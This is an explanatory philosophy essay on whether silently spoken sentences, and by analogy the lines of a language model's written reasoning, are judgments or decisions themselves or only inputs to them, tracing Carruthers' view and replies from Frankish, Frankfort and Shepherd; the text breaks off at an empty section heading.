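# Whether inner speech and written reasoning steps are judgments or only inputs to judgment

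## Judgments, inner speech and reasoning traces

Inner speech is silent speech to oneself in a natural language such as English. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to thinking, and in particular to judgment. When a person settles a question and silently says the answer, that sentence might be the judgment itself, or it might only lead to a judgment or express one. A similar question now arises for language models, since many of them write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

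Suppose someone reads about shrinking Arctic sea ice and says inwardly "polar bears are endangered". Months later the person still believes it and gives money to a conservation charity because of it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the inner sentence is a sensory event that changes what the person believes only after further processing. He rejects the natural view that the person's mind was made up in those words. Now suppose a user asks a language model whether 2100 will be a leap year. The model writes "2100 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so it is not a leap year", and then answers "No". If the model judged anything here, was that line the judgment, or was it text the model used in reaching one?

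### Judgments and standing beliefs

Believing, doubting, hoping and supposing are propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years. Someone else may hope or fear that it will, which is a different attitude to the same proposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, philosophers usually divide the attitudes into belief-like ones, such as suspecting and expecting, and desire-like ones, such as wishing.

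At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely comes to mind. This is a standing belief, one that stays stored when he is not thinking about it. When the thought does come to mind, philosophers call the belief occurrent.

Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from other attitudes by their causes and effects. According to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence typically causes a belief, which then serves as a fixed point in further reasoning and disposes the believer to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. People who accept this still disagree about what has these causes and effects. Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, perhaps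 a sentence in an inner code. Others hold that it is a pattern of dispositions, as extraversion is. On a strict version of this second view, no passing thought is a belief, because a thought is a brief event. So it is usually more useful to ask whether an inner sentence is a judgment than whether it is a belief.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, define a judgment as "a cognitive mental act of affirming a proposition" and a belief as a state. On their view, reasoning about what is true normally ends in a judgment, and the judgment normally produces a belief, because the thinker has put the proposition forward as true in a way that lasts. They call how people get from judgment to belief "ineffable", though perfectly familiar. Much of the dispute about inner speech is about this step.

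That dispute needs a slightly stricter notion of judgment, as an event that concludes a piece of reasoning about what is true and directly gives rise to a belief. The word "directly" matters because Carruthers' causal-role test allows no further cognitive activity between a judgment and the belief it produces. Harry's occasional thought about ties does not qualify, because he is recalling a view he already had, not concluding any reasoning. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses a harder case, that of people who sincerely affirm that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though their own were superior. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that such people have the belief or that they lack it. It is then equally unclear whether they have made the judgment in the strict sense.

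### Judging, supposing and entertaining

A person can also understand a sentence without taking a view on whether it is true. H. H. Price's example, in the Gifford lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (I)*, was "There is a mouse in the bathroom". Anyone who understands the sentence knows what it would be like for it to be true, but a hearer with no reason to accept or reject it may do neither. Price called understanding a proposition in this way "entertaining" it, and took entertaining to be the common element in doubting, supposing and assenting. Someone may doubt a claim, then suppose it for the sake of argument, and later assent to it, while entertaining it throughout. Price thought that people do sometimes entertain a proposition without any further attitude to it, but not often.

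Supposing is easier to confuse with judging, because it too involves treating a proposition as true. It can also have similar effects on behavior. Shah and Velleman point out that someone who assumes something is disposed to act as if it were true. On their view, people adopt an assumption because it is useful in an inquiry and drop it when it stops being useful, whereas a belief responds to evidence. An affirmation counts as a judgment only if it is made with the aim of getting the truth right, which is why people cannot judge at will in the way they can tell themselves a story.

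The wording of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it expresses a judgment. A mathematician who inwardly says the declarative sentence "there is a largest prime number" in order to derive a contradiction from it has not judged that there is one. A line in a model's written reasoning may likewise state either a conclusion or an assumption that the model will discard two lines later, and the model does not always mark assumptions with the word "suppose".

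Researchers also disagree about whether people can entertain a proposition before judging it. According to what psychologists call the Cartesian theory, a person who encounters a new proposition can accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. According to the rival Spinozan theory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, people believe a proposition as soon as they encounter it. They may reject it later, but doing so takes attention and effort. If the Spinozan theory is right, a sentence that merely occurs to someone affects their beliefs more than Price's account suggests.

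### What inner speech is, and why it seems to have a sound

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) deliberately describes inner speech in neutral terms, as a mental phenomenon tied to a natural language and often available to introspection. It is hard to be more exact without taking sides. Langland-Hassan, in *Inner Speech*, starts from a standard definition, the subjective experience of language without audible articulation, and removes whatever some theorist would dispute. This leaves only "inner language", which is hardly more informative than "the little voice in the head". Langland-Hassan advises treating such definitions as ways to point out the phenomenon, much as ornithologists might list the marks of a new bird before they know whether it is a single species.

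People differ a good deal in how much inner speech they report. One study gave participants a beeper that went off at random and had them note what was in their minds just before. On average, inner speech turned up in about a quarter of the samples, but some people reported it nearly all the time and others rarely. Vicente and Martinez Manrique, in *Inner Speech*, mention other studies that put the share at 75% or higher. They also note that inner speech is often just a fragment, such as "the meeting!" or "not this way", which would mean little to anyone else, although people also report thinking in full sentences. According to the entry on inner speech in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a few people probably have none at all, but current methods probably can't identify them.

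Most accounts hold that inner speech has a sensory side, which they attribute to auditory-verbal imagery, or mental images of the sounds of words. One reason is that saying a sentence inwardly is rather like hearing oneself say it aloud. Another is that people can tell silently that "eye" rhymes with "tie" and that "wood" does not rhyme with "blood". They could not tell this from the spelling, so they seem to be comparing sounds.

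Laboratory work fits this picture. When the brain issues a command to move, it also makes an internal duplicate, called an efference copy, which it uses to predict what the movement will feel or sound like. Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, had participants produce a speech sound inwardly at a precise moment while an audible one played, and found signs of such a copy even without lip movement. This suggests that the inner "sound" may be the brain's prediction of speech that is never spoken. Other experiments, reviewed by Cohen and Zhang (2026) in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, support this idea. During inner speech, the motor areas for speech become active slightly before the auditory cortex does, and "loud" inner speech makes an outside noise seem quieter than "soft" inner speech does.

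Some philosophers disagree. Christopher Gauker holds that inner speech itself has no sound, and that auditory images only represent it and do so wrongly, as having sound. Theorists also disagree about whether the inner voice includes meaning. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds that it consists only of sounds, and that understanding them is a separate, unconscious process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think an inner sentence represents both its sound and its meaning. Deaf signers seem to have inner signing as a counterpart to inner speech, so the sensory side need not be auditory.

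### Global broadcasting

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that consciousness makes a sensory event in one part of the brain available for the rest to use. In his global workspace theory, many specialized processes run unconsciously and in parallel, alongside a workspace that holds only a few items at a time. According to *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*, attention amplifies one of the unconscious processes, the amplified content enters the workspace, and the workspace distributes it widely to the other processes, which is called global broadcasting. Baars (1997) counts inner speech among the contents of consciousness, along with visual imagery, bodily feelings and the perceived world.

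The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed how the brain implements the theory. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* explains that, in his version, a person consciously perceives an object when it becomes "globally available to multiple brain systems" through neurons with long fibers, which are especially dense in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortices. The person can then use this information to reason, make decisions and form long-term memories. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* adds that this is a theory of access, meaning what information a person can report and use, and that it may leave part of conscious experience unexplained.

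If a content is available to the systems that form beliefs and make decisions, we still know fairly little about what those systems will do with it. Once "polar bears are endangered" is in the workspace, a person may remember a documentary that supports it, feel sad, and start planning to donate, or nothing may happen. A line from a song is broadcast just as widely, and nobody comes to believe it just because it was broadcast.

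Carruthers (2011) builds on this view with a theory in which people know their own attitudes through the same "mindreading" faculty they use to know other people's. The faculty's only access to these attitudes is through broadcast sensory contents, including inner speech.

### Reasoning traces, and two senses of "token"

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. The model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the user's question and its own output so far, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one and adds it to the text, which the model then processes at the next step through a mechanism called attention. So by the time the model writes "No" about the year 2100, the line about divisibility has become part of its input, just as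 the question is. This process doesn't require sounds or images, but as in inner speech, a system produces sentences in a natural language and then takes them in again.

In philosophy, a "token" is a particular occurrence of a type. If a person says "polar bears are endangered" inwardly on Monday and again on Friday, those are two tokens of one type of sentence. A belief token is a particular sentence or event that is itself a belief or judgment. A text token is a unit of writing, often shorter than a word, so a trace of five thousand text tokens might contain forty belief tokens, one, or none.

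A reasoning trace might contain no judgments because language models have no beliefs, though philosophers have not settled whether they do. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that older work granted beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on the most permissive theories. Language models might have beliefs on more theories than that if their internal representations turn out to be complex enough.

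### Three readings of a sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups views about inner speech and thought into three kinds: inner speech expresses thoughts, it facilitates them, or at least some of it is thought. Applied to judgment, these views give three readings of a sentence. On the constitutive reading, the sentence is the judgment, and the thinker makes up their mind by producing it. On the input reading, the sentence is one cause of a later judgment. On the report reading, the thinker has already judged, and the sentence expresses the result.

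The same reading doesn't have to apply to every sentence. Someone who has known the date of a meeting for weeks and says inwardly "the meeting is on Thursday" while packing a bag is probably reporting a judgment. Someone else may say it tentatively, notice that Thursday is a public holiday, and conclude that the meeting must be on Wednesday. In that case the sentence was an input to a judgment that contradicts it. A third person, comparing two emails, may have no settled view until the words come, which is the sort of case the constitutive reading fits best.

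Two of the readings can also be true of one sentence on one occasion, since a sentence can report a judgment already made and then serve as input to another. But it cannot be a judgment and also cause, or later express, that same judgment. Carruthers' present view combines the report and input readings by treating inner speech as both expressing attitudes and broadcasting a content to the rest of the mind. In 1996, as Vicente and Martinez Manrique recount, he argued instead that natural language is the vehicle of some of our thoughts, which is close to the constitutive reading.

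The three readings of the leap-year line differ in ways that an experimenter could hope to test. If the model's internal computation had already fixed on "No" before the line began, the line looks like a report. If changing "not by 400" to "and by 400" would flip the answer, the line serves at least partly as an input. The constitutive reading also requires that writing the line itself settled the matter, with no further step in which the model accepted the line.

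## "Polar bears are endangered": Carruthers' argument that the inner sentence is not a judgment

Carruthers developed his argument about inner sentences while asking how people know their own attitudes. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four answers. Three of them accept that people can introspect their beliefs and decisions, meaning that they can know them directly, in a way no one else can. Carruthers defends the fourth, which holds that people learn about their own attitudes by applying to themselves the mindreading they use on others. He thinks people can still introspect their perceptions and mental images, including the imagined sounds of inner speech.

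This exception could defeat his view, because if some inner sentences are judgments, then anyone who notices one is introspecting a judgment. The worry is most pressing for psychologists who divide thinking into two systems: System 1, which is quick, automatic and mostly unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and often uses inner speech. A defender of introspection could concede that people have no direct access to System 1 and still hold that they have direct access to whatever they conclude slowly and in words. Carruthers replies that System 2 contains events people can introspect, but that none of them is an attitude. "Polar bears are endangered", said silently at the end of reflection, looks like a counterexample, so he has to explain why it isn't one.

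### The argument step by step

Carruthers argues that someone who wonders whether polar bears are endangered, and then judges that they are, has settled the question. Under the causal-role test, a judgment must produce a standing belief, so that the person still holds the view next month, and must also make the view immediately available for decisions, such as choosing a charity. It must do both without any further cognitive activity in between, because someone who still has to work out whether to accept a claim has not yet judged that it is true.

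With P standing for any proposition, the argument runs as follows:

1. A judgment that P concludes a piece of reasoning about whether P. It produces a standing belief that P and makes P available to guide action, with no further cognitive activity in between.
2. When someone says "P" in inner speech, what occurs is a sensory image of the sentence, which the mind broadcasts to many systems at once.
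3. Such a sentence leads the person to believe that P, or to act as if P were true, only by one of three routes: through a wish to be consistent with what they take themselves to believe, through a wish to keep a commitment they take themselves to have made, or through the kind of check people apply to testimony.
4. Each of these routes involves further cognitive activity between the sentence and its effect.
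5. So the inner sentence "P" is not a judgment that P.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the sentence is the judgment has to reject at least one premise.

### Three routes from the sentence to belief

The person in the earlier example reads about Arctic sea ice, says "Polar bears are endangered" inwardly, and months later gives money to a conservation charity. In each of Carruthers' three explanations of how the sentence led to the donation, further processing comes between the two. Philosophers call this mediation.

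On the consistency route, the person interprets the sentence as a sign of what they think, and comes to believe that they believe polar bears are endangered. This belief is about themselves, and it could be true even if the bears were thriving. When the charity's appeal arrives, they remember that this is their view, want to act like someone who holds it, and donate. The sentence therefore affects their behavior only through their interpretation of it and their desire for consistency. Any belief needs some desire before it affects behavior, but someone who judged that the bears were endangered would have to care about bears but wouldn't also have to care about living up to their own opinions.

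The commitment route draws heavily on the philosopher Keith Frankish, who holds that people can adopt a claim as a policy. The person takes the inner sentence as the moment they made up their mind, and so as committing them to think and act from then on as if polar bears are endangered. Again they have to interpret the sentence, since the same words could have been practice for a talk. They also have to remember the commitment later and want to keep it. If they didn't much mind breaking promises to themselves, they might say the sentence with full conviction and then carry on as before.

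On the testimony route, the person doesn't need any thoughts about themselves. They treat the sentence roughly as they would treat the same remark from a friend, and check whether it fits with their other beliefs. Polar bears hunt seals from the ice, the ice is shrinking, and a documentary last year made the same point. The sentence fits, so they accept it and store it. This time they end up with a belief about polar bears, as the causal-role test requires, but the sentence leads to that belief only through the check. The check could have led them to reject the sentence, so the question was still open after the words had occurred. If some event settled it, that event was the wordless acceptance at the end of the check.

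Carruthers thinks inner speech reaches the rest of the mind by the same channel as heard speech. If he is right, it is less surprising that people would need to check their own words as they would a friend's. People also say things inwardly just to find out how they sound, and sometimes decide that they sound wrong.

### What the argument leaves alone

Carruthers exempts perceptual judgments from his claim. Suppose a visitor to a zoo looks over a wall and sees a polar bear. By the time the visual image reaches the workspace, the visitor's visual system has already classified the animal, so the visitor sees it as a polar bear, just as they see it as white and large. The mind broadcasts the classification as part of the percept, and the systems that form beliefs and plans can use it without a later step that turns the percept into a judgment. An example in Carruthers (2025), in *Introduction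 and Background Assumptions*, fits this exception well. People seem to be aware of judging that a shelf is too high to reach before they get a footstool, and a person can see that a shelf is too high.

The exemption for perception does not extend to inner speech. People hear meaning in words as directly as they see a bear in a white shape, but they can understand a sentence and still doubt it. Seeing a bear represents a bear, whereas hearing "there's a bear" represents a remark about one. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people sometimes doubt their eyes too. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and someone who has measured them still sees a difference without believing in it. Since people can reject what they see, the exemption has to rest on the weaker point that they normally believe it without a further step.

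Carruthers also allows that inner speech is thinking, and he doesn't deny that a sentence can bring back a memory, reveal a contradiction, or lead someone to a conclusion they would otherwise have missed. In an interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he separates two uses of the word "thought". When people say "I was thinking to myself", they usually mean inner speech or visual imagery, and he agrees that thoughts in this sense are conscious. Philosophers and scientists of the mind, he says, use the word more narrowly, for judgments, decisions, intentions and goals, which on his view have no sensory character. Inner speech can therefore help produce a judgment without being one, much as a remark in the jury room can help produce a verdict.

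### Knowing one's own mind by interpretation

Carruthers' argument about inner sentences is part of his interpretive sensory-access theory, which holds that people know their own attitudes by mindreading. He set out the theory in his book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). On this theory, the mindreading faculty infers other people's attitudes from what they say and do, and one's own from the same kinds of evidence plus inner speech and images. In a review essay on the book, the philosopher Uwe Peters describes this process as swift and unconscious.

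Gilbert Ryle had a similar idea in the mid-twentieth century. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Opacity of Mind*, Ryle thought that a person can learn what they are thinking from their "silent soliloquy", much as a listener learns it from their speech. The reviewer points out that this is more plausible than the caricature of Ryle, in which people must watch their own behavior to find out that they are thinking about the weather.

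One reason an inner sentence needs interpreting, even by the person who produced it, is that its words don't settle which attitude it expresses. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, a paper from the mid-2000s, Carruthers uses the example "The door is open". A speaker might use this sentence to state a belief, ask a question, order someone to close the door, or suppose something for the sake of argument. Tone of voice helps only a little. People often speak flatly, and even a sharp tone could mean either disapproval or a command, so a listener may need to know who has authority over whom. Similarly, to treat "polar bears are endangered" as a judgment, the person has to consider the context, such as the article they had just read.

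Carruthers' other reason, in the same paper, rests on the common view that one system turns thoughts into sentences and another works out what sentences mean. Before speaking, a person can use the second system to check whether their words will convey what they mean. This works only if the second system doesn't already have the intended message. Otherwise it would miss mistakes, like a proofreader who knows a text too well. Carruthers suggests that inner speech also passes from the first system to the second. The sentence therefore arrives without the thought that prompted it, and the person has to reconstruct that thought.

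Carruthers' theory doesn't match how thinking feels, since people seem simply to know what they think. He calls this the illusion of immediacy, and he told Ayan that it comes from a shortcut in how people understand one another. When someone says "I want to help you", the listener has to work out whether the speaker is sincere and means it literally. Also checking whether the speaker has misread their own mind would be far slower. The mindreading faculty therefore works on the assumption that people know their own minds directly. When people turn it on themselves, the same assumption makes their own thoughts seem transparent. This explains why the feeling of direct knowledge would exist even if the theory is true, so the feeling isn't much evidence against the theory, though it isn't evidence for it either.

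Carruthers draws his positive evidence from psychiatric and developmental conditions and from experiments in which people confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give false accounts of their own attitudes. He argues that if people had a separate faculty for introspection, some disorder should damage it but not mindreading, or the reverse. Other researchers think they have found such cases in schizophrenia and autism. Carruthers disagrees and told Ayan that people with either condition have trouble understanding themselves as well as others.

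These findings bear on how people learn what they have judged, but much less on whether the inner sentence is itself the judgment. Someone could accept them all and still say that "polar bears are endangered" was a judgment, and that the person had to interpret the sentence to know this. Carruthers once allowed for that position.

### How Carruthers' view developed

In the late 1990s Carruthers held the opposite view. In *Conscious thinking*, he argued that inner speech partly constitutes conscious propositional thinking. He did not extend the claim to thinking in pictures, as someone might do when working out how to fit awkward boxes into a car trunk. He also presented the link between language and conscious thought as a fact about how human minds work, which other minds might not share.

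Carruthers assumed at the time that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows of it without interpretation. If inner speech merely expresses thoughts, he argued, then people interpret their inner speech as they interpret other speakers, and the thoughts behind it aren't conscious. Thoughts that never reach inner speech aren't conscious either, because people know of those by interpretation too. He concluded that either the inner sentences are part of the thoughts themselves, or nobody has conscious propositional thoughts. He found it "somewhat more reasonable" to keep conscious thoughts, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended that choice and that readers could choose the other option.

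Carruthers eventually came to hold that the inner sentence is not a judgment, but in his mid-2000s paper he still allowed that it could be one. There he distinguished the content of a thought from the attitude the thinker takes to it. If inner speech is part of thinking, he argued, then a person can be directly aware of the content, that polar bears are endangered. But whether they are judging it, supposing it or wondering about it depends on what the sentence goes on to do in the mind, and nobody can tell that from the sentence alone. He concluded that there might be conscious thinking without conscious judging, because even if the sentence were a judgment, the person would not know directly that it was one.

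By 2009 he had gone further, arguing that the inner sentence has the wrong kind of effects to be a judgment, because it affects belief only through extra steps. After *The Opacity of Mind* and *The Centered Mind* (2015), Carruthers (2017) made the broadest version of the claim in *The Illusion of Conscious Thought*, arguing that episodic thoughts (thoughts as passing events) are always unconscious on either of two popular accounts of consciousness. On the first account, a state is conscious if the mind broadcasts it globally. Carruthers thinks that only sensory-based contents are broadcast this way, so judgments never are. On the second, a state is conscious if the person is aware of it without interpreting themselves, and he thinks people know their judgments only by interpretation.

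*Explaining our Actions* (2025) makes an important change to Carruthers' argument about judgment and belief. In *Belief and Knowledge*, a summary of one chapter, Carruthers describes a juror who weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty. Drawing on Frankish, he thinks that in many such cases the result is an intention, though most philosophers would call this a textbook case of forming a belief. The juror has committed herself to reasoning and acting in future on the assumption that the defendant is guilty.

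The consistency and commitment routes both reappear in the juror's case, with a new objection to each. If the juror later acts on her commitment directly, her state has the wrong direction of fit for a belief. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, whereas an intention is for making the world match it. If she instead remembers making up her mind, concludes that she must believe the defendant guilty, and acts so as to be consistent, she does have a belief, but it is about what she believes rather than about the defendant. In 2009 the objection was that these routes were too indirect. Carruthers now thinks that they often don't produce a belief that P at all.

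Frankish describes the same commitments but calls them beliefs, as most people would. The disagreement is partly about the word, but there is also a practical difference. New evidence of innocence should weaken a belief without any decision by the juror, whereas she may have to reconsider an intention and drop it, as people do with plans. Both seem to happen to people who have made up their minds, which may be why Carruthers says "many" cases and not all.

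The 2025 book also suggests a shorter argument that the inner sentence is not a judgment. In *Mental actions*, Carruthers counts inner speech as something people do, even when it feels more like listening. In the book's introduction, he denies that judgments and decisions are actions. If both claims are right, saying "polar bears are endangered" inwardly is an action and so can't be a judgment. This argument doesn't use the causal-role test. It won't persuade anyone who shares Shah and Velleman's view that judging is a mental act of affirming something, and the example Carruthers works through in *Mental actions* concerns a decision rather than a judgment.

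### Whether any judgment is conscious

Carruthers claims both that the inner sentence is not a judgment and that judgments are never conscious. The 2009 argument about the three routes supports only the first claim. Even if no inner sentence is a judgment, people might be conscious of their judgments in some other way. Some participants in the beeper studies report thoughts without words or images. If these reports are accurate, a person could consciously judge that polar bears are endangered without saying anything to themselves. Carruthers disputes this evidence, but he needs a separate argument to do so, because the argument about sentences does not rule out conscious judgments without words.

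Carruthers agrees that inner speech is conscious. If judgments are never conscious, as the 2017 paper concludes, then no inner sentence is a judgment. A reader convinced by that paper therefore doesn't need the three routes, but has to accept more than they require: a theory of what consciousness is, and a claim about either what can enter the workspace or how people know their judgments. Someone who accepts global broadcasting but thinks the workspace also admits abstract, non-sensory contents could reject the 2017 conclusion and still accept Carruthers' 2009 claim that the inner sentence is not a judgment.

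The word "never" also needs qualifying. If the zoo visitor judges that there is a polar bear behind the wall, and the mind broadcasts that judgment as part of what the visitor sees, then at least one kind of judgment is conscious. Carruthers can accept this and still say that thought is never conscious if he uses "thought" in his narrow sense, for attitudes with no sensory character, which excludes perceptual judgments. With that restriction, the slogan that there is no such thing as conscious thought is much less startling than it sounds.

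### The premise that carries the weight

Few people would object to the premise that an inner sentence is a broadcast sensory image, except those, like Gauker, who deny that inner speech has a sound. The argument depends mainly on the causal-role test, particularly the words "no further cognitive activity". Carruthers' more lenient test from the late 1990s shows how much those words matter. It counted an inner sentence as a thought if the sentence had the causes and effects of that thought and no other event with the same or nearly the same content came in between.

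Under that older test, from a decade earlier, the sentence would probably have passed on two of the three routes that count against it in 2009. On the consistency route, the event in between is a belief about the person, "I believe that polar bears are endangered", and on the commitment route it is the adoption of a policy. Neither has quite the same content as the sentence, though one could argue about how similar is too similar. At the time, Carruthers listed Frankish's policies as one of three ways in which an inner sentence could be part of a thought. The sentence clearly fails only on the testimony route, because the mind has to represent the same claim again to check it. By 2009, Carruthers' standard had changed much more than his account of what happens after the sentence.

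Carruthers' stricter standard needs to rule out only certain steps between a judgment and its effects, such as inference or evaluation that could go either way depending on what else the person believes and wants. This is reasonable, because if the matter could still go either way, it is hard to see how the person had settled it. The standard can't rule out all intervening steps, since storing and retrieving a memory both take processing, and nobody thinks this stops an event from being a judgment.

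Someone who thinks the inner sentence is a judgment could reply that a promise is a promise as soon as someone makes it, even though keeping it takes memory and a wish to be reliable. Perhaps making up one's mind in words is similar, and people who can do it simply have a standing wish to keep their commitments. Philosophers have made this kind of reply mostly against Carruthers' parallel argument about decisions.

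The 2025 revision makes the strict wording less important for judgment. If the consistency and commitment routes usually end in something other than a belief that P, the sentence fails the test on those routes however short they are. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that the juror, who has heard the evidence and made up her mind, may not believe the defendant is guilty. People who find that implausible will probably go back to arguing about mediation.

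On the remaining route, testimony, the person does come to believe that polar bears are endangered, so the result depends on whether they check the sentence before believing it. If the Spinozan theory is right, the belief comes first and any check comes later. A sentence that ended a stretch of reasoning and then produced belief in this automatic way would come close to passing Carruthers' test. He could reply that an overheard remark would produce belief just as automatically, so the belief would not depend on the person's having reached a conclusion. But the test requires only that the event conclude some reasoning and that nothing further have to happen, and psychologists don't yet agree on whether anything further does.

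## "I shall write to my representative": does a further mental step disqualify a decision?

Suppose the person worried about polar bears says inwardly "I shall write to my representative" and writes the letter that evening. Carruthers uses this example to extend his argument from judgments to decisions. It is a good test of his claim about mediation because most people have a fairly clear idea of what a decision does. The person weighs reasons until the decision settles whether to write, and then they only have to write the letter or change their mind.

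Carruthers thinks the sentence "I shall write to my representative" doesn't settle what the speaker will do until the speaker takes it as a decision. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, traces this argument to Carruthers' 2007 paper *The illusion of conscious will*, which requires a genuine decision to be "the last deliberative mental event" leading to the action. On his account, more deliberation follows the sentence, much as it does on the consistency route from an inner sentence to belief. The speaker first comes to believe "I have decided to write to my representative". They intend to write only after unconscious practical reasoning combines this belief with a standing desire to do what they have decided to do.

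In his view, the sentence helps to cause the letter, but not in the way a decision would. He concluded in 2007 that "there is no such thing as conscious deciding".

### Frankish's two levels

In *How we know our conscious minds*, a peer commentary on Carruthers' 2009 article, Keith Frankish (2009) defends a mixed position that Carruthers had rejected, on which people know their unconscious thoughts by interpretation but can introspect their conscious ones. He says this requires no introspective mechanism beyond those Carruthers already recognizes. If some inner sentences are decisions, people can introspect those decisions along with the rest of their inner speech.

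To argue that some inner utterances are decisions, Frankish divides the mind into two levels. Unconscious processes run at the lower level, and conscious reasoning, often in words, happens at the higher level. Someone wondering whether a letter would do any good is reasoning at the higher level, and "I shall write to my representative" ends that reasoning. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Frankish suggests that inner utterances can count as decisions if they "terminate reasoning processes at the higher level and on the relevant topic".

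Processing continues at the lower level after the sentence, but on the two-level view, this processing is what gives the sentence the effects of a decision. In philosophers' terms, it realizes the role of a decision, much as the switching of transistors realizes addition in a pocket calculator. It would be odd to say that the calculator doesn't add because the transistors do it instead. Similarly, the belief that one has decided and the desire to follow through are how a human mind makes decisions in words, so they don't replace the sentence as the decision.

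Carruthers accepts much of this picture but draws the opposite conclusion. Shepherd reports that Carruthers thinks the details of the two-level account support him, because on that account too the sentence leads to action only after the person unconsciously believes they have decided and wants to do what they have decided. For Carruthers, a belief and a desire producing an intention is practical reasoning, at whatever level it happens. So the reasoning about whether to write continues after the sentence and ends with an unconscious event.

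The calculator comparison has a weakness that helps Carruthers. The transistors switch while the calculator is adding, but the belief that one has decided comes after the sentence and is about it, so the belief looks more like an effect of the sentence than something that realizes it. A defender of the two-level view could compare the sentence to a banknote instead. A banknote is money partly because shopkeepers will accept it later, but it is money before it is spent because people are already disposed to accept it. Similarly, if a speaker is already disposed to treat sentences like "I shall write to my representative" as final, the sentence could be a decision as soon as it occurs.

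Frankish's earlier paper, *Language, consciousness, and cross-modular thought* (2002), raises a further difficulty for his own reply. He observes there that much inner speech consists of "whims, fancies, and absurd ideas" that people dismiss at once. He suggests that when the solution to a problem pops into someone's head, the words may come first and the evaluation afterwards, as the person "hears" and reacts to them. "I shall write to my representative" can pop into someone's head in this way too. It would then be a proposal, and the decision would come when the person accepted it. If the acceptance is wordless, the decision isn't a sentence. If the person accepts it by saying "yes, I'll do that", Carruthers's question about the first sentence applies to those words too.

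### Deciding as a commitment

Another way to defend the sentence is to say that people decide by committing themselves in words. Frankfort, in *A new argument for 'Thinking-as-Speaking'*, uses speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. In his example, someone working out when to leave home for a meeting asks themselves how long the journey takes and which transport is most reliable, then settles on 10.30. "Deciding" can mean this whole activity or just the event at the end. Frankfort holds that the final event is a silent speech act, by which the person commits themselves to leaving at 10.30.

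How a person words a decision affects what they are committed to. "I must leave the house at 10.30 at the absolute latest" is a stronger commitment than "Around 10.30 should be fine". Frankfort therefore thinks that the decision's content and force are settled only when the person says the words, so no earlier mental state could have fully represented it. If he is right, the sentence cannot merely report a decision already made.

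The hardest case for this view is a person who just says "10.30". Such a short utterance seems to add nothing to an intention the person already had. Frankfort replies that the utterance works like pointing. The person has been holding the options in short-term memory, in words, and "10.30" picks one out. One mental state represents the option and another represents the intention to select it, but no single state represents both. This is not a very convincing account of when the person made up their mind, because someone who already intends to select 10.30 has apparently settled on it, even if the content is spread over two states.

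The argument also concerns the sentence's meaning rather than its effects, which are the subject of Carruthers' objection. He could grant that "I shall write to my representative" commits the speaker and still say that the commitment has no effect unless the speaker cares about it.

### What comes between the words and the action

Shepherd doubts that the extra belief and desire exist in ordinary cases. He imagines an agent, Z, who would like to leave work early. She comes to believe that leaving would be best, spends a few more seconds going over the reasons for staying, says "I'm leaving" to herself, and stands up. On Carruthers' account, after Z says this and before she stands up, she has to come to believe that she has decided to leave and combine that belief with a desire to do what she has decided.

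Shepherd is suspicious of both the further desire to do what one intends and the belief that one has made a decision. Leading accounts treat an intention as more than a belief plus a desire, because it has an executive part that is enough to start the action. Someone who intends to leave therefore needs no further desire to do what she intends. The belief is odd because the practical reasoning system's job is to make decisions, so it would have little use for information from elsewhere in the mind that a decision has been made.

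This objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that Z has formed an intention by the time she finishes speaking, which Carruthers denies. If saying "I'm leaving" doesn't create the intention, something else must, and he suggests that the belief and desire do.

Shepherd has a better point about timing. Frankish originally introduced the extra belief and desire to explain intentions to act later, which people have to plan around and protect from temptation. Z stands up at once, so she has nothing to plan around and no time to be tempted. But this point applies less well to Carruthers' own example. Unless the letter writer starts writing immediately, "I shall write to my representative" concerns a later action. Remembering that one decided to write, and wanting to stick to it, may well be part of how the letter gets written.

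Even if Shepherd is right about Z, her sentence may not be her decision. He uses the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, on which deciding is a momentary act of assenting to a plan, and a person decides consciously if they are aware of the act for as long as it lasts. Mele says this assent is not the same as saying "I will do X" in inner speech. On this account, Z consciously decides to leave at the moment she says "I'm leaving", but the words only accompany the decision. So people might make conscious decisions even if Carruthers is right that no inner sentence is a decision.

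Carruthers seems to have made at least one exception. In another 2009 paper, he allowed that a decision about where to direct one's attention can sometimes be conscious, as when someone doing a jigsaw says inwardly "I must pay attention to the shape". Shepherd finds this puzzling and asks why decisions about other actions should be different. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) left some room for exceptions in his conclusion that there are "hardly any kinds of conscious propositional attitude".

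### The finger and the cursor

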